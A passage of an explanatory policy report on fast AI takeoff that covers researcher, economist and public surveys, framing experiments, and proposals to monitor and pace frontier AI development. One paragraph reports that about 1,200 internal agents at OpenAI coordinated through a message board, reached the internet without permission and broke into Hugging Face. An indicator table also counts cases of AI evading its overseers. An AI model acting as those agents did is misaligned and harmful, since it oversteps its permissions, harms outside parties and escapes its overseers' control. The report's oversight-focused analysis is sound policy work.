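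The chart is unfair to some of the people on it. Kapoor and colleagues cite Amodei's compressed century as an example of the view that ignores obstacles, but Amodei spends much of his essay discussing them. Kapoor and colleagues also rely on the disputed assumption that people and organisations will limit the pace of change more than AI's abilities will. That assumption would be much less plausible if AI could do the work of reorganising a company or a ministry.

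The writer Noah Smith doubts that the argument over an explosion matters much in practice. In the introduction to Naam's sceptical essay, Smith takes no side on whether one will happen, but expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects either way, writing that "The AI of 2040 is going to look godlike". Even if Smith is right about 2040, how quickly AI gets there still matters to anyone who has to prepare. If a law takes three years to pass, a government that starts now could pass four in a row before 2040, learning from each, but would not have time to pass even one before an explosion in 2027.

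## What the public, AI experts and economists expect

If familiar terms lead people to expect too little from AI, they should expect less change than forecasts of a fast takeoff predict. Economists do expect less, even when they assume very rapid progress in AI. AI researchers mostly take an intelligence explosion seriously but disagree about how likely it is. Americans are uneasy about AI, but it is harder to tell from polls how much change they expect, because a person can think AI is moving too fast without expecting it to speed up.

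### AI researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify all the other risks. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

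All but two interviewees were willing to discuss, or at least speculate about, an intelligence explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research. The two exceptions disliked the term. This doesn't show that the others expected an explosion, and 16 of the 25 interviews contain technical doubts about explosive growth. The interviewers had asked directly whether people were "skeptical of parts" of the idea, which made doubts more likely to come up. Only two researchers clearly rejected the premise that AI could recursively improve itself.

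Researchers at the leading companies were more likely to see a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company staff said they discussed the subject regularly and with their leaders' encouragement. One academic said raising it at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers see new models first, which may make them better informed. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have an incentive to impress investors.

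The 20 out of 25 can't be read as 80% of all AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% agreed to take part. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven through a search for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement. People who have written about an intelligence explosion are more likely than other researchers to take it seriously, whether or not they believe in it.

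A wider sample has a different problem, because many AI researchers have never studied the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The share of experts who are concerned therefore depends partly on who counts as an expert. The survey can't show whether learning about the arguments makes people worry or worried people seek out the arguments.

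Larger surveys depend less on which individuals were chosen, but they are older. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked researchers to suppose that machines outperformed people at every task, and to estimate the chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years later. The median answer was 10%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. A 2022 survey in the same series allowed 30 years instead of two, and the median answer was 60%. The median respondent that year also gave an argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct.

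So the typical researcher thought a fast takeoff was possible but did not expect one. That may have changed, because the largest survey of this kind, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), polled its 2,778 researchers in October 2023, before coding agents were widely used and before anyone had measured an acceleration at an AI company.

### Economists

The most detailed evidence on what economists expect comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid participants.

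Respondents forecast US economic growth, first based on their own view of the future and then for three scenarios in which AI progresses slowly, moderately or rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. AI researchers finish in months or even days what would have taken years, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and the public gave it 18%. The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth in the late 2040s.

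| Group | Own view | If AI progress is rapid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 points |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.5 points |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 1.7 points |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3 points |

AI experts expect rapid progress in AI to add more than twice as much to growth as economists do. At 3.5% a year, the economy doubles in 20 years, and at 5.3% it doubles in a little over 13. But all four groups' forecasts are far below explosive growth, which would double output in less than three years. Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%, but the typical one gave only a 10% chance of growth above 9.3%.

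The economists mostly doubted that the abilities described in the scenario, such as outperforming every freelance software engineer, would transform the economy quickly. Because those abilities were specific, vague terms are unlikely to explain the low forecasts. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the economists pointed to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, an ageing population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some thought that mass unemployment or social unrest could themselves reduce growth.

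Karger and colleagues also found that economists disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI would become. Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. If the new finding is right, persuading economists that AI will soon be superhuman would change their growth forecasts less than one might expect, because those forecasts also depend on their views about bottlenecks and the speed of adoption.

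But the rapid scenario is not quite a fast takeoff. It describes AI in 2030, so respondents had to judge what would happen over the following 20 years, including whether AI would improve itself. The instructions also reminded them that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay the use of AI, which may have lowered their forecasts.

The sample has weaknesses too. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 121 (2.5%) ended up in the sample. The economists who took part were younger and more European than those invited, and only two of the 69 were chosen for being well known. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the main results, but it can't correct for economists who are unusually interested in AI being more willing to spend eight hours on the subject. The survey also closed before the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic appeared.

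### The public

Polls agree closely on how many Americans think AI is developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow. About three quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for a similar question in February. Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose, and 19% said the pace was about right. Some of the people who choose "about right" in other polls may therefore have no firm opinion.

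People who say "too fast" are objecting to AI's pace, not predicting it. A truck driver in the AP-NORC poll who expects self-driving trucks to take his job could give that answer without expecting an intelligence explosion. In a March poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. That supports the claim that people used to expect too little, though they may misremember what they expected.

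Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In June 2026, 71% told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024 (*More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago*, 2026). Only 5% expected more jobs. When CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May about AI's effect on the number of jobs, without naming a period, 65% expected a decrease and 18% an increase. The share expecting an increase may be higher in the CBS poll partly because CBS reported no "not sure" answers, while 14% of Pew's respondents gave one.

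People's expectations for their own jobs are less clear. In a September poll of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), more workers expected AI to make their own jobs easier than harder, though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. But many also fear losing their own jobs soon. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

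If workers are right, one in five of them will lose a job to AI in that time. Economists expect an unemployment rate of only 6% in 2030, even in the rapid scenario. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most people who lose a job find another, and some workers may name a high number to express worry. Still, workers who give such answers don't seem complacent about the next few years.

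Public feelings about AI have also become slightly more negative. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 50% a year earlier, and 9% were more excited than concerned, down from 10%. Another 37% felt both equally. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes had become more negative after two years of improvement, with the strongest shift among young adults.

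Few polls ask when people expect AGI or superintelligence, and the answers are hard to interpret. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports surveys from 2023 in which American adults guessed how many years away various kinds of AI were. Among those who didn't answer "never", the median guess was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Taken literally, these medians put superintelligence three years after AGI but at the same time as human-level AI, although specialists often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" for much the same thing.

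Many respondents were probably guessing what the terms meant as well as when the technology would arrive. Someone who thinks AGI means a better chatbot can expect it within two years without expecting much to change. In a Swedish survey of 1,026 people, by contrast, only 28% expected AGI at all, and the typical expected date was more than 20 years away. Because the answers vary so much, nobody can calculate how long the public expects a takeoff to last.

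### Whether wording changes beliefs

To find out whether a term caused a belief, researchers have to give randomly chosen groups different wordings and compare their answers. A poll at a single moment cannot show this. Two experiments come close to testing the claims about framing, and both found little effect.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and BaoBao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth was a control group. Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, and they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Reading any of the three messages made people somewhat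 more concerned about unemployment but did not change which policies they supported.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that publicising shorter timelines will change policy. It is weaker evidence about takeoff speed, because all three messages were about when jobs would be lost rather than how quickly AI would improve afterwards.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether language that makes AI sound human changes how people see it. Between January and May 2026, they had Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about losing control of AI, whether it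 would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, and whether it was good for society. The analysis covered 815 people who passed a reading test.

In the results for the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the wordings on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The evidence for language models alone was less clear. It favoured no difference on seven measures, was inconclusive on five and weakly suggested an effect on one.

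A separate group of 97 people became much more negative about AI's effect on society, and less confident that testing could make it safe, after reading articles warning that AI could cause catastrophes. They did not become noticeably more likely to expect AI to replace human work, and it was unclear whether their views on loss of control changed. This evidence is weaker than the main experiment's because it compares the same people's answers before and after reading, with no control group.

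Neither experiment compared "AGI" with "superintelligence" or "powerful AI", or tested the effect of comparing AI to the internet. Both measured immediate reactions, and Hou and colleagues note that hearing the same language for years could have effects that cannot be detected in one session. For now, the claim that familiar terms lead people to expect too little rests mostly on what those terms leave out, with little measured effect on audiences. The claim that dramatic terms lead people to expect too much has no better experimental support.

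The wording of a survey question can have a much larger effect than the wording of an article. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, yet it is 69 years later. Earlier surveys in the series also found that researchers gave later dates when asked how likely an event was within a fixed number of years than when asked how many years it would take to reach a fixed probability.

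Since AI researchers give such different answers to nearly equivalent questions, polls of people who have never heard of a takeoff need even more care. A better question would describe the change without the disputed terms. METR (2025) tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. They asked how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers at various research tasks by 2027. Researchers could test the effect of framing directly by putting a similar question to people who had just read differently worded versions of the same forecast.

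## Proposals to monitor, slow and prepare for a takeoff

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. To slow it down, a government would first need to know how fast it is developing, and a few companies hold most of that information. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to obtain it, develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for the effects. They argue that governments have to do this in advance because a takeoff would move faster than normal policymaking.

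### What companies could report

California and New York already require developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and evaluate their models' risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. But Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify what to report. Internal use can be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents internally on separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face.

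*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes indicators that companies could track. The table lists some of them, with reasons to interpret each one cautiously.

| Indicator | What a change could mean | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | AI could take over more of the research | Success on tests may not carry over to real work |
| How the company divides its computing power | It is running more AI researchers | Cheaper models do more work on the same chips |
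| Share of spending that goes on computing instead of staff | Machines are replacing labour | Bigger training runs also raise the share |
| How researchers spend their time | People are checking research instead of doing it | Staff may record their time badly |
| Number of researchers | The company needs fewer people | Companies also hire and dismiss for other reasons |
| Cases of AI evading its overseers | Oversight is failing | Better monitoring also finds more cases |

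Tests of how well AI does research should give the earliest warning, because AI has to be able to do a job before a company can give it that job. They can also give false alarms, since models often do better on tests than in real work. The share of research spending that goes to running AI would move a little later but is harder to dismiss. Under the spending method described earlier, a self-sustaining loop requires a company to spend at least half its research budget on running AI, so a rise from 10% to 30% in a year would be a warning. Headcount would probably change last, since Anthropic was still hiring while its pace of progress doubled.

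Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using several indicators together. They would worry if a company let AI make more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in the AI's work. Because some of the data is commercially sensitive, they suggest that companies report it to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. But totals could hide the most important change, a jump at a single company. If one of three equally large companies raised its spending on AI researchers from 10% to 40% of its budget and the others stayed at 10%, the average would rise only to 20%.

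Governments could also place independent evaluators inside companies, as Chan and colleagues suggest, much as the US nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that the laboratories have not given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. thezvi also doubts that any law could define a risk report in a way that would be hard for an unwilling company to game.

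### A wait before a new model joins the research

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a think tank) counts more than 1,300 signatories. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

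In September, Amodei asked for a slowdown, arguing that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a full pause, because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He proposes a law that combines risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and limits tied to a model's abilities.

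The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. The company could still use the model for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before the company uses it to build the next one.

A 75-day wait would not delay research by 75 days, because the company could keep using its previous model. If research goes *g* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then

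delay per round = length of wait × (1 − 1/g)

For example, if the new model would double the pace, a company that works with the old model for 75 days gets as much done as it would in 37.5 days with the new one, so it loses 37.5 days.

| Pace of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times as fast | less than 1 day | 4 days |
| 1.33 times | 3.5 days | 19 days |
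| 2 times | 7 days | 37.5 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 68 days |

If each new model speeds up research by a third, six rounds of development might take 8, 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 and 1.9 months, or 26 months in total. A 75-day wait before using each new model for research would add 19 days to each round, for a total of 30 months. The wait would have a stronger effect after that, because the company would finish each new model before it could use the previous one for research. Each round would then have a minimum length, which rules out the runaway growth in the simplest models of takeoff but not very fast growth.

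Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gets delays of similar size from the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both figures are very uncertain, and they assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater abilities, so a company might avoid it by making many small upgrades. Twenty upgrades that each made research 5% faster would together make it 2.7 times as fast, and perhaps none would trigger the wait.

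Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this absurdly short. He imagines that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach dangerous levels, in which case six waits would add only 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during them. Lifland estimates the actual delay at two to four weeks but sees some value in practising the method.

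Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But in Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that nobody outside Anthropic can check either measure, since the company sets its own schedule and decides what counts as safety work.

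### Limits on ability or computing power

Governments could instead limit how much AI improves in a given period, an option that Chan and colleagues list. If the limit were one point a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, a company's models that would otherwise gain 12 points in the first year, 24 in the second and 48 in the third could gain at most 12 points each year.

Such a rule would need a better measure than anyone has. METR spent months inside Anthropic and still considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace plausible, so a company near the limit could dispute the result. The company would also learn a model's score only after training it.

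Amodei and OpenAI prefer fixed thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei would block models above a certain level of ability unless safety had improved to match, though he does not propose specific values for the threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Both proposals work only if regulators can judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment can settle disputes about that yet.

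The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Chips are easier to count than AI abilities are to measure, but better algorithms would weaken the limit over time. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, regulators would have to cut the limit by two thirds annually to keep its effect constant.

### Objections to slowing down

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while companies with many small custom models cannot. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which partly answers this objection, but a start-up trying to reach the frontier would still face costs that incumbents can more easily afford.

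Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability. The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring officials to approve each model. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

Any company that waits also risks losing ground to one that doesn't. A law could bind every American laboratory, but not Chinese ones. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would fit within that lead, but the extra year or two he hopes for mostly would not. To widen the lead, he supports three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to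 The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He also wants to block China's remote access to data centres and protect American models from theft.

Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far more than any likely lead would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. The dispute is mostly about how long safety research needs, since export controls might provide one more year but only an agreement could provide ten.

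A government could also misuse the power to halt research. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. Freedom Bunker quotes a similar objection from the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would help in ordinary cases, but hearings and appeals may be too slow for an emergency.

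Finally, delay postpones the benefits of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If each year of delay loses 10 million lives, as in the earlier example, a four-month delay would be worth the lives lost only if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 2,400.

### Preparing for a takeoff that nobody stops

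Emergency plans save time because officials can settle disagreements beforehand. Chan and colleagues want plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI. A plan could state, for example, that if two companies report that AI does most of their research, the government will inspect their data centres within a week. They also suggest arranging with data centre operators how to pause particular research without shutting down everything else. War games are a cheap way to find badly chosen triggers, which could cause expensive false alarms.

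Governments could respond faster if they used AI themselves, but this could also make it easier for a leader to rule without officials' cooperation. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend AI systems that follow the law, public information about how the government's AI should behave, and good AI tools that help citizens and civil society detect and contest abuses.

Some defences take years to build. New medical treatments against engineered diseases need laboratories, trials and factories, and legal safeguards need legislation. If a defence takes four years to build and a takeoff is two years away, starting today leaves society without it for the first two years of the takeoff. Waiting until the takeoff begins extends that to four years, which could contain decades' worth of technological change.

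### Where governments stand

The United States has a voluntary agreement but no federal law that limits the pace of AI. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord does not name a common auditor or a standard testing method.

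On December 3, the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Their board committees will aim to meet by then too. Because the accord covers training, it could reveal some problems before a model is released, but it does not require anyone to slow down.

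Several bills would go further. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they define broadly enough to include AI that matches human cognitive abilities. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Casar says slowing development is not enough.

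In September, Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown and described the idea that AI will destroy the world as a hoax. According to the Business Times, safety legislation has become more likely since the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The European Union's strict product liability rules take effect on December 9.

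The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't commit them to limit their research. A limit would also need a way to check compliance, since either country could otherwise continue the research in secret. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that government and industry work together to develop verification technology and build a data centre whose use outsiders can fully verify. IFP also wants the United States to use its existing talks with China to prepare for such checks.

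### What is worth doing either way

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues present IFP's proposals as measures that governments are unlikely to regret. The proposals in this section differ a good deal in how likely governments would be to regret them.

| Measure | If AI progress stays gradual | If a fast takeoff comes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on automated research | Better forecasts of jobs and growth | An early warning |
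| Medical defences | Protection against natural epidemics | Protection against engineered ones |
| Faster government | Better public services | Laws that are less out of date |
| A waiting period for new models | Little benefit, but little delay | Time to study each model before it builds the next |
| Verification technology | Little use without an agreement | A way to enforce a limit between rivals |
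| Strict limits on ability or computing power | Delayed benefits for little gain in safety | More time for safety research |

The first three are worth having in either case. A waiting period is closer to insurance, and the delay it causes grows with the danger. If each new model speeds up research by only 5%, a 75-day wait sets research back four days, but if each one doubles the pace, the wait sets it back more than a month. A strict limit on computing power doesn't adjust in this way, because it holds back a harmless model as much as a dangerous one.

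Verification technology may never be used, but it takes a long time to develop. If governments wait for clear evidence of a takeoff before they start work on it, they may agree on a limit that neither side can check.
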